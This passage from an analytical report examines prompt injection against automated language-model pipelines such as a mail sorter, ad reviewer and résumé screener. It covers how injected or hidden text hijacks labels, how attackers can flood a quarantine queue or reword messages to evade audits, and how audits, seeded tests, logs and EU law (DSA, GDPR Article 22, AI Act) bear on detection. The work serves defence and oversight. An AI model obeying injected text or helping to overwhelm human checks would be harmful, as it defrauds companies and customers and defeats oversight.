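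Some defences also make a model less likely to report an attack. Repeating the user's request after each piece of retrieved text reduced the average attack success rate from 17.0% to 10.4%, but the two models then identified manipulation less often and more often carried on as if the planted text weren't there. This is fine for the message being sorted, but the company gets no warning that someone is attacking its sorter.

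### Flooding the quarantine queue

The quarantine queue gives an attacker a new target. Suppose the model sends 150 of the 250 daily attacks to the queue, along with 75 legitimate messages. A clerk who needs two minutes per message can check 240 in an eight-hour day, so the queue of 225 is just manageable. If an attacker then sends 2,400 messages with obvious injected text, less than 5% of the company's daily mail, the clerk has ten more days of work.

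The flood works only if the model recognises these messages, so the attacker doesn't need any of them to fool it. Reading one message per run keeps the messages in separate prompts, but the same clerk still has to divide their time among them.

The company now has several bad options. If it releases messages that have waited too long, the attacker can hide a serious attack among the crude ones and wait for its release. If it deletes them, honest customers lose their mail. If it tells the clerk to hurry, the clerk may approve unsafe actions, a problem Beurer-Kellner and colleagues raise about tired or overloaded human approvers in general.

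Ordinary code can reduce the load by grouping near-identical messages so that the clerk checks one from each group, but an attacker can get around this by having a language model reword every message. Limits per sender help only until the attacker uses more addresses. Putting known customers first is more reliable, provided the code can verify that the mail comes from them. The flood then mostly delays mail from unknown senders, and unread messages stay in quarantine instead of being released automatically.

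Honest strangers whose mail was quarantined would still wait without knowing why. The company could send every quarantined sender an automatic reply with a phone number, but an attacker could then learn from the replies which texts the model had recognised.

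## Finding hijacked decisions that nobody reads

The quarantine queue contains only messages that the model flagged as suspicious. At the invented company, the 20 messages a day that hijack the model's decision bypass the queue and reach the accounts department labeled "routine". A clerk who recognizes one as a scam will probably delete it as missed spam, without suspecting that its text caused that label. Unless the company checks for hijacked decisions, it may discover the problem only by losing money.

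### How many decisions a person would have to check

A company can look for hijacked decisions with an audit sample, a random selection of past decisions that a person checks. If 20 of a day's 50,000 decisions are hijacked and the company checks 500, each hijacked decision has a 1% chance of being in the sample. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the 20 is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%.

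The number of checks needed for a 95% chance depends on the hijacked share of all decisions, which is 20 / 50,000 = 0.04%. As with an attacker's repeated tries, the chance that n random checks all miss is (1 − share)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − share)

If 0.04% of decisions are hijacked, n is about 7,490 checks, which takes fifteen days at 500 a day. If the checker recognises only half of the hijacked decisions in the sample, the share that checks can reveal falls to 0.02%, and n doubles to about 14,980 checks, or thirty days.

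A more resistant model makes hijacked decisions rarer, so sampling takes longer to find one. The table assumes 250 attacks a day and a checker who recognises every hijacked decision.

| Attack success rate | Hijacked decisions a day | Checks for a 95% chance | Days at 500 a day | Hijacked decisions by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 20 | 7,490 | 15 | 300 |
| 2% | 5 | 29,960 | 60 | 300 |
| 0.5% | 1.25 | 119,830 | 240 | 300 |

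The last column is the same in every row because a 1% sample catches one hijacked decision in 100 on average, however slowly they accumulate. The company should expect about 100 hijacked decisions before the first one turns up in the sample, and 300 before it can be 95% sure of having seen one. It would have to check a tenth of its mail to bring the 300 down to about 30. A hundred may be tolerable if each one only misfiles mail, but it is far too many for a pipeline that can send out customer records.

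### Checking the riskiest decisions more often

The company can sample some kinds of mail at a higher rate than others. A fraudster gains from the label "routine" only if the message asks for something valuable, so ordinary code could pick out "routine" messages that request a payment or contain new bank details. If 1,000 messages a day fit that description and all 20 hijacked decisions are among them, the share rises to 2%, and checking 149 of these messages would give the company a 95% chance of finding at least one hijacked decision on the first day.

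This works only if the code picks out the right messages, so the company should keep checking some of the others at random. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of error checks in an American food-assistance programme, offers some support for this. It compared an AI-only review, which covered only the cases an AI system had flagged, with a combined review, in which unflagged cases could still get an ordinary review. When the AI flagged every error it could detect, 21 jurisdictions reached the study's target with the AI-only review and 27 with the combined one. When it flagged 60% of those errors, the numbers were 17 and 25.

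Nobody in that simulation was trying to avoid the flags, but a fraudster who learns which messages the company checks will write messages that avoid those checks. A mail sorter therefore probably needs the random part of the audit more than a benefits office does.

### Seeded tests

Seeded tests can reveal a weakness before a real attacker exploits it, whereas an audit can reveal an attack only after it has happened. The company sends harmless test items with known correct labels through the live pipeline and checks whether injected text changes the result. For the mail sorter, a test item might be a fake payment request whose correct label is "spam", with injected text meant to get it labeled "routine". A program can compare the pipeline's labels with the correct ones, so no person has to read anything.

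The rarity of real attacks doesn't matter here, because every test contains an attack. If the tested form of attack succeeds 8% of the time, the formula gives ln(0.05) / ln(0.92), or 36 tests for a 95% chance of at least one failure. That is less than 0.1% of a day's mail. At a success rate of 0.5%, the company needs 598 tests, which it could run in a day, while the random audit would take 240 days.

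Passing all 36 tests is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If 5% of attacks succeeded, the pipeline would still pass every test 16% of the time, and real attacks would hijack 12 or 13 decisions a day.

Seeded tests also reveal only the forms of attack that the company thought to include. For example, tests made up entirely of commands can't show that false evidence works. The company should vary the text across the 36 tests, because a single text might happen to fail against this sorter every time while a differently worded one gets through. Quarantined messages are a good source of new test texts because they show what attackers are trying.

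The tests should run in the live pipeline because a copy may lack the weakness, as Isbarov and colleagues found with simulated GitHub jobs. But a successful test would send a fake payment request to the accounts department, so the program that moves the mail needs a list of test messages to divert, and the model must not see that list.

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends testing with known injection patterns as part of ongoing assurance. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), which tested injected text in security logs, recommends repeating the tests whenever the model or the prompt changes. Running a small batch of tests daily would also detect changes the company didn't make, such as a supplier's update to the model.

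### What to record for a later check

A checker who opens a suspicious email in an ordinary mail program sees the version the sender designed for people. If the injected text is invisible there, the checker sees no cause for the wrong label and assumes the model made an ordinary mistake. The company therefore needs to keep the exact text the model received. A program could show that text next to the displayed email and highlight any words that appear in only one of them.

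The record should also include the versions of the prompt and the model. Without them, someone might rerun the message months later on a newer model, get the correct label and conclude that nothing was wrong. The original label has to be in the record too, because even the same model may give a different answer the second time.

The pipeline's actions belong in the log too, because it can produce a correct label and still take a wrong action, as in AppOmni's test on ServiceNow. David C suggests logging enough to identify suspicious activity, which could include the model's full input and output, tool use and calls to other software.

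Storing the log costs little, because at 1,200 characters a message the invented company's mail comes to about 60 megabytes a day, and the company has to save each version of the instructions only once. Privacy is a bigger problem, because the log is a second copy of everyone's mail. The company needs to restrict access to the log and set a date for deleting it, but must keep it long enough to trace attacks. If the audit takes fifteen days to find a hijacked decision and the company keeps records for seven, it can no longer trace the attacks from the first week.

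Some methods can search a saved input for the text that caused a bad output. *TracLLM* (2025) starts with a wrong answer and looks for the passages that led the model to it. *PromptLocate* (2025) includes a test in which an attacker spread injected text over three consecutive product reviews to make a summary mention poor quality. The method had to pick out the contaminated reviews, which would lead an investigator to the accounts that posted them.

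TracLLM relies on users, detectors or developers to find a wrong answer first, so it can't replace an audit. But once they find one, it can help the company identify the injected text that caused it. The company can then search the log for similar text and may find hundreds of hijacked decisions at once.

### Label counts and rejected answers

*LLM-as-classifier* (2025), a framework for sorting text with language models, names injected text as a risk and recommends watching for statistically significant changes in how often the model assigns each label. This signal is too coarse to detect 20 hijacked decisions a day. If the model normally labels 20,000 messages a day "routine", that number varies by about 110 through chance alone, and holidays or the end of the month will change it much more.

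A narrower count is more useful. If ten payment requests a day from unknown senders normally get the label "routine", an increase to 30 would be hard to miss. But if the attack was already under way when the company measured the normal rate, the count will never show a rise.

David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their text, so failed calls to tools or other software may reveal an attack in its early stages. A sorter without tools makes no such calls, but its program rejects answers that aren't on the list of labels. If it normally rejects five a day and suddenly rejects 40, someone may be experimenting. An attacker who has already practised on a private copy won't cause these failures.

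### Disagreement with another classifier

The company could also train a simple classifier that only weighs words on its old mail, and compare its labels with the sorter's. The classifier can't follow instructions, so a command that steers the language model probably won't push the classifier towards the same label.

The two will also disagree about plenty of legitimate mail. Suppose they disagree on about 2,500 messages a day, including 15 of the 20 hijacked decisions. Hijacked decisions then make up 0.6% of the disagreements, about fifteen times their share of all the mail. Checking 500 disagreements at random gives a 95% chance of including a hijacked decision, compared with 18% for 500 messages chosen from all the mail. These numbers are assumed, and an attacker can make them worse by adding the harmless padding that spammers already use against word-based filters.

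A second language model would disagree less often about honest mail, but it may also fall for the same attacks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Neither result is about injection, but in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, attack texts also carried over between models.

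Song's experiment used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that had written the material, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by a different model raised this to 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from that model's ability rather than from using a different model. A cheap, lightweight model did no better than the original model reviewing its own work, which is discouraging for a company that wants to check 50,000 labels a day at low cost.

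The second model's instructions also affect how many errors it catches. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) had two models review material with 145 planted errors, and both found only a small fraction. Adding one sentence that told them to verify what they read roughly doubled the number they found.

The second model shouldn't see the first one's label. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false verdict from an earlier screening could change a checking model's decision even though the checking model could inspect the evidence itself. The paper also found that suppressing the influence of earlier verdicts can remove helpful corrections. That loss is acceptable in an audit, because a second opinion that follows the first can't reveal that the first was hijacked.

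### Complaints

In the payment fraud, the real supplier is most likely to complain, after noticing that an invoice is still unpaid. This may take a month, and by then the sorter has made 600 hijacked decisions. The supplier will complain about the missing payment rather than the sorter's label, so whoever handles the complaint has to think to check how the fraudulent request got through. A legal right to contest an automated decision also helps only if someone suspects that the decision was wrong.

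The company's own staff could complain much sooner. The accounts clerks see all 20 fraudulent messages every day, and could quickly report mail in the wrong queue if they had a button for it. If someone then checked what the model had received for each reported message, this could well be faster than any of the statistical methods. It wouldn't help with messages that go to the spam folder, which nobody opens, or with a pipeline whose labels only trigger other programs.

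### How well people catch errors

A checker may recognise fewer than half of the hijacked decisions, the share assumed in the audit arithmetic. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed an average of 51.1% of those images.

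Asking seven people and taking the majority verdict didn't help. If each person is right less than half the time, a majority is wrong even more often. But an audit only has to find cases worth investigating, so one checker's suspicion should be enough for a closer look, even though this produces more false alarms.

People miss rare targets mainly because they become more willing to say that nothing is there. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. They found a large shift towards answering "absent" when targets were rare, but no reliable change in people's ability to tell targets from other items. Radiologists and airport security officers didn't differ significantly from novices. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the published average may be too high.

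Most of the rare targets in those studies appeared in 2 to 5% of trials, far more often than one in 2,500. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, based on millions of searches in a smartphone app about airport screening, calls the detection of extremely rare items "disturbingly poor". Searching images differs from reading mail, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that controlled studies of people overseeing AI mostly use artificial tasks, so the size of the problem in a real mail audit is unknown.

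Checkers also do worse when they can see the machine's answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated system that they believed was a real AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports a similar bias among physicians who used a real language model in a randomised study.

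Showing a checker the label "routine" and asking whether it is correct invites this error. It is better to have the checker label the message before seeing the sorter's label, and let a program compare the two. This will produce many disagreements that have nothing to do with injection. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), two people who independently judged 60 model outputs agreed on 83.3% of them. If the checker and the sorter agreed at the same rate, a daily sample of 500 messages would produce more than 80 disagreements, and someone would have to look at the recorded text behind each one.

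Repetition makes people less careful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But according to the blog Hyrax, testers in Anthropic's comparison stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while an automatic classifier stopped 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a reason to want this result, but the decline suggests that a company should split 500 checks among several people or into short sessions.

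Airports use planted targets to keep screeners alert. Many countries require a system that projects fake weapons into the X-ray images of real bags and notifies the screener immediately after a correct detection that it was a test. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the principle with students who looked for a letter T among Ls. The students found more of the rare real targets when they also completed 50 extra trials with known targets, mixed in with the others, and received feedback after each one. The benefit was largely limited to targets that resembled the planted ones. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, however, inserted test cases did not improve detection compared with having two people screen each case.

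The method is still worth trying in a mail audit, because it also measures how much the checkers miss. The company could replace 50 of the 500 sampled messages with invented examples of hijacked decisions. This lowers the daily chance of including a real hijacked decision only from 18% to 17%. If the checkers recognise 25 of the 50, their recognition rate is probably between 36% and 64%, and the company can use that in the formula instead of a guess. The estimate will be too high if real attacks are harder to recognise than the invented ones.

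*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that human oversight also depends on whether interventions work. At Cline, traces of the attack were public for 12 days before the project removed its triage job, and the team then revoked the wrong token. The people checking the mail sorter need the authority to stop it, and the company needs another way to handle 50,000 messages a day while the sorter is off.

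## European law on decisions made without a person

No general European rule requires a person to read a language model's decision before it takes effect, but three laws can apply to companies that run unattended pipelines. The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and other services that store or pass on content for their users. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts automated decisions that have serious consequences for a person. The AI Act sets requirements for AI systems with certain high-risk uses.

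| Pipeline | DSA | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act's high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company sorting its own mail | No | Rarely | No |
| Advertisement reviewer on a platform | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Support desk | No | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Résumé screener | No | Yes, unless a person really decides | Yes, from December 2027 |

These laws are most helpful to people whom a system wrongly refuses. Attackers usually inject text to get a wrong approval, and the person who benefits from that approval has no reason to object.

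### What platforms must disclose

Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires any service that stores content for its users to tell them why it removed or restricted something they posted. The explanation must disclose whether the service used automated means to find the content or to decide what to do with it. If a language model rejects an honest advertisement, the advertiser should therefore learn that a program was involved and how to challenge the decision.

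An approval requires no explanation to anyone.

Article 15 requires platforms to publish regular reports on their moderation, including indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated systems. Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* describes the new standard format, which sorts all moderation data into fifteen categories, one of them scams and fraud.

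The usefulness of the error rate depends on which errors a platform counts. If a platform reports the share of removals it later reversed, the figure leaves out wrong approvals. The platform could instead have people check a random sample of approvals, but Article 15 doesn't specify a method.

The act's preamble has a similar emphasis. It calls for automated tools reliable enough to keep errors to a minimum, but it includes this among the safeguards against the unjustified removal of legal content.

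None of this applies to the hypothetical mail sorter, because a company that reads mail addressed to itself isn't storing or passing on content for anyone else. The preamble also excludes email services from the definition of online platforms.

### What the official count of automated decisions includes

Online platforms must also send their explanations, without personal data, to a public database. In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 367 active platforms and 3,804,771,378 entries from the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Of the decisions explained, 43% were fully automated, or about nine million a day.

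The European Commission's *API and Schema*, which lists the fields that platforms fill in, requires every entry in the database to name at least one restriction on content, payments, the service or an account. An approval obtained through prompt injection therefore never appears there.

Platforms classify their own decisions as fully automated, partially automated or not automated. A separate field records whether a program found the content, so an entry can combine automated detection with a human decision. No field records what kind of program made the decision, so the nine million could include decisions made by language models, simple word filters and checks for missing product details, with no way to tell how many came from each.

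A few shopping services also dominate the total. Maynard's *EU · DSA Transparency Database · Monthly* reports that Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month, while the whole database receives about 630 million entries. The 43% is therefore a poor guide to how social networks moderate posts or review advertisements, but it does show that platforms routinely restrict content with no person involved in the decision.

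### Who can challenge a wrong approval

When a platform restricts an advertisement, Article 20 of the DSA gives the advertiser at least six months to complain free of charge. The platform must decide the complaint under the supervision of qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. This is the clearest requirement in the DSA that a person be involved, though one employee could supervise a program that drafts hundreds of decisions.

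Complaints do correct many errors. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions about users' content or accounts in two years. These reversals would be about 0.3% of the platforms' decisions if they had restricted content at the current rate throughout. The error rate could be much higher, because many people don't complain, particularly about a single product listing.

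Users can also take a dispute to an independent body outside the courts. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. People with strong cases are more likely to bring a dispute, so the 52% isn't an error rate for all platform decisions either.

If the hidden text had worked, the seller of the military glasses would have had no use for these rights, and someone else would have had to report the advertisement. Article 16 of the DSA lets anyone notify a service of content they consider illegal, and the DSA's definition of illegal content includes sales that break consumer protection law. Platforms must give priority to notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations that a national authority has recognised for their expertise and independence.

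Under the DSA, if the platform leaves the advertisement up, the person who reported it has the same legal right to complain as an advertiser whose advertisement was removed. They can also take the dispute to the independent bodies. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and three other platforms. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) lists potentially violating content that a platform left up among the disputes the body accepted.

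In practice, the rules still favour the fraudster. A platform may process the first report automatically, as long as it tells the user that it did so. If a language model handles the report by rereading the advertisement, the same injected text can mislead it again. The platform has to involve a person only if the user then complains about the result, and a busy user whose report of an obvious scam is refused will often not complain.

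An independent body may also decide too late to help, because it has 90 days, or up to 180 in very complex cases, and a scam campaign may be over within a week. The platform doesn't have to follow the body's decision.

Outsiders can also look for wrong approvals in the public archive of advertisements that Article 39 requires the largest platforms to keep. Each advertisement must stay in the archive until a year after it was last shown. A consumer group could search the archive for scams instead of relying on seeing them by chance. But the archive doesn't have to contain the page behind the advertisement or the text the reviewing model received, so it may not reveal that injected text caused the approval.

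Reports are also untrusted content. A dishonest seller could put injected text in a report about a competitor to make the model remove an honest advertisement. The appeals would work well against this attack, because the competitor would receive an explanation and have a strong reason to appeal. Platforms must also temporarily stop processing reports from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones.

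### The cost of having people review everything

A law could require a person to approve every advertisement before it runs. The main objections are cost and delay. Spending 30 seconds on each of the nine million fully automated decisions a day in the official database would take about 75,000 hours, or some 9,500 people working eight-hour days without weekends. That is a lot of people, but 367 platforms could perhaps employ them between them. However, the database covers only restrictions, so this estimate leaves out approvals, which a rule against hijacked approvals would have to cover.

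If a platform received a million advertisements a day and a person needed one minute to check each one and the page it links to, the platform would need almost 2,100 reviewers a day. Any backlog would delay honest advertisers. The reviewers would also miss some scams, especially if scams were rare. In the invented mail sorter example, the company would need 52 clerks to read all 50,000 messages at 30 seconds each, and it would then have little reason to keep the model.

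This is a good argument against reviewing everything, but the platform could still review the riskiest approvals. If 20,000 of the million advertisements come from new advertisers, 42 people could check those. Fraudsters would respond by buying or stealing older accounts, but that is more expensive than opening new ones. The platform could also check a random sample of the other approvals.

The DSA contains no such requirement. Its preamble rules out any general obligation to monitor content, partly for good reason, because platforms that had to check everything might remove a lot of legal content to be safe. But a duty to check a sample of approvals and publish the share that were wrong would be much less burdensome and would fill the most obvious gap in the error rates.

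### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

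A decision can fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even when a person is at the end of the process. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a German bank's refusal to lend to a woman. The bank had relied on a score that SCHUFA, a credit information agency, calculated automatically. If only the bank's refusal were a decision, SCHUFA's calculation would count as preparation and Article 22 wouldn't apply to it.

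The EU Court of Justice ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the Court read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. The judgment concerned the article's original wording, which the Commission proposed to change in November 2025.

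The ruling matters for any pipeline in which an employee formally approves a model's output. The output may itself count as the decision if the employee almost always follows it, while Article 22 probably doesn't apply if the employee weighs it against other information and often departs from it. Because the test is how much weight the output has in practice, a company can't settle the matter by writing in a process description that an employee makes the decision.

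### Job applicants and people with support tickets

A model that rejects applicants before anyone reads their résumés makes the kind of decision Article 22 was written for. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* (Felz, Nauwelaerts and Portnoy, 2024) reports that European regulators have indicated the SCHUFA ruling may extend to employment. The ruling may therefore also cover a recruiter who reads only the résumés the model ranks highest.

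The employer needs one of the three legal grounds, and consent is a weak one, since an applicant who wants the job can hardly refuse. The employer must also tell applicants in advance that it makes such decisions automatically. This helps honest applicants who are rejected by a strict defence against injected text, because they know that a program decided and that they can ask for a person to look again, though they won't know that the defence was the reason.

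Article 22 offers no remedy when an applicant's hidden text works, because the other applicants can't contest that person's label. An honest applicant whom the model correctly rated a "potential match" might lose an interview to someone whose hidden text produced a "strong match".

Ordinary ticket sorting usually falls outside Article 22, since sending a question about a late parcel to the wrong team has no legal or similarly significant effect. But if a label automatically closes an insurance claim or leaves someone without electricity, the effect is serious enough that the company should expect Article 22 to apply.

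The European Data Protection Board (2025), which coordinates Europe's data protection authorities, notes that even showing someone particular content through a recommender system could be a "decision" if it has serious consequences. By the same reasoning, a company can't avoid Article 22 by labelling a refusal as a "priority".

If someone else's injected text pushes a customer down the queue, that customer is in the same position as the honest applicant, because the model labelled the customer's own ticket correctly.

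When injected text makes a support agent send out customer records, other parts of the GDPR apply. The company must have adequate security, and it must normally report a breach to the authorities within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. If nobody checks the outgoing mail, the company may never become aware of the breach, in which case the 72-hour period does not start.

### What the AI Act will require from December 2027

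The AI Act is the only one of the three laws with a duty aimed directly at manipulated inputs. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. Security measures must, where appropriate, address inputs designed to make the model err, which describes injected text well but false evidence less well. An employer could argue that an applicant who invents a job is lying rather than exploiting a vulnerability, though the argument is weaker if the lie is in text that only the model can see.

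The article sets no maximum attack success rate. Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details, but they are late. This is one reason the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

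Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system. They must be able to understand its limits, remain aware that they may trust it too readily, override its output and stop it. The article doesn't require them to read every output, so an employer could probably meet much of this duty with an audit sample, seeded tests and staff who have the authority to turn the system off. The company using the system must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which is long enough to trace an attack that an audit finds after fifteen days.

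Annex III includes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, so a résumé screener is high-risk. If an office worker sets one up in a general tool such as Workspace Studio, the employer could probably become the legal "provider" of a high-risk system and have the provider's duties as well as the user's.

A type of screener that is lawfully on sale or in use before the deadline is exempt from the new duties as long as its design doesn't change significantly. This gives companies a reason to keep an old screener, even though newer models resist injected text much better. Much could depend on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change.

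Annex III of the AI Act lists systems that rank emergency calls but not general mail sorters, so the purpose of the sorting matters more than the technique. Even in a listed area such as recruitment, a sorter that only sends documents to the right department would probably qualify for an exemption for narrow procedural tasks. The act's preamble gives classifying incoming documents as an example of such a task. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, and a provider relying on it has to document why it applies.

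Systems that review advertisements aren't in Annex III either, although systems that target job advertisements at particular people are. The DSA partly fills this gap for platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU. They must assess and reduce the serious risks their services create, including through deliberate manipulation, and submit to independent audits. Smaller advertising platforms don't have these duties. An auditor could reasonably ask how often injected text gets a scam approved, which would address the problem better than any right of appeal.
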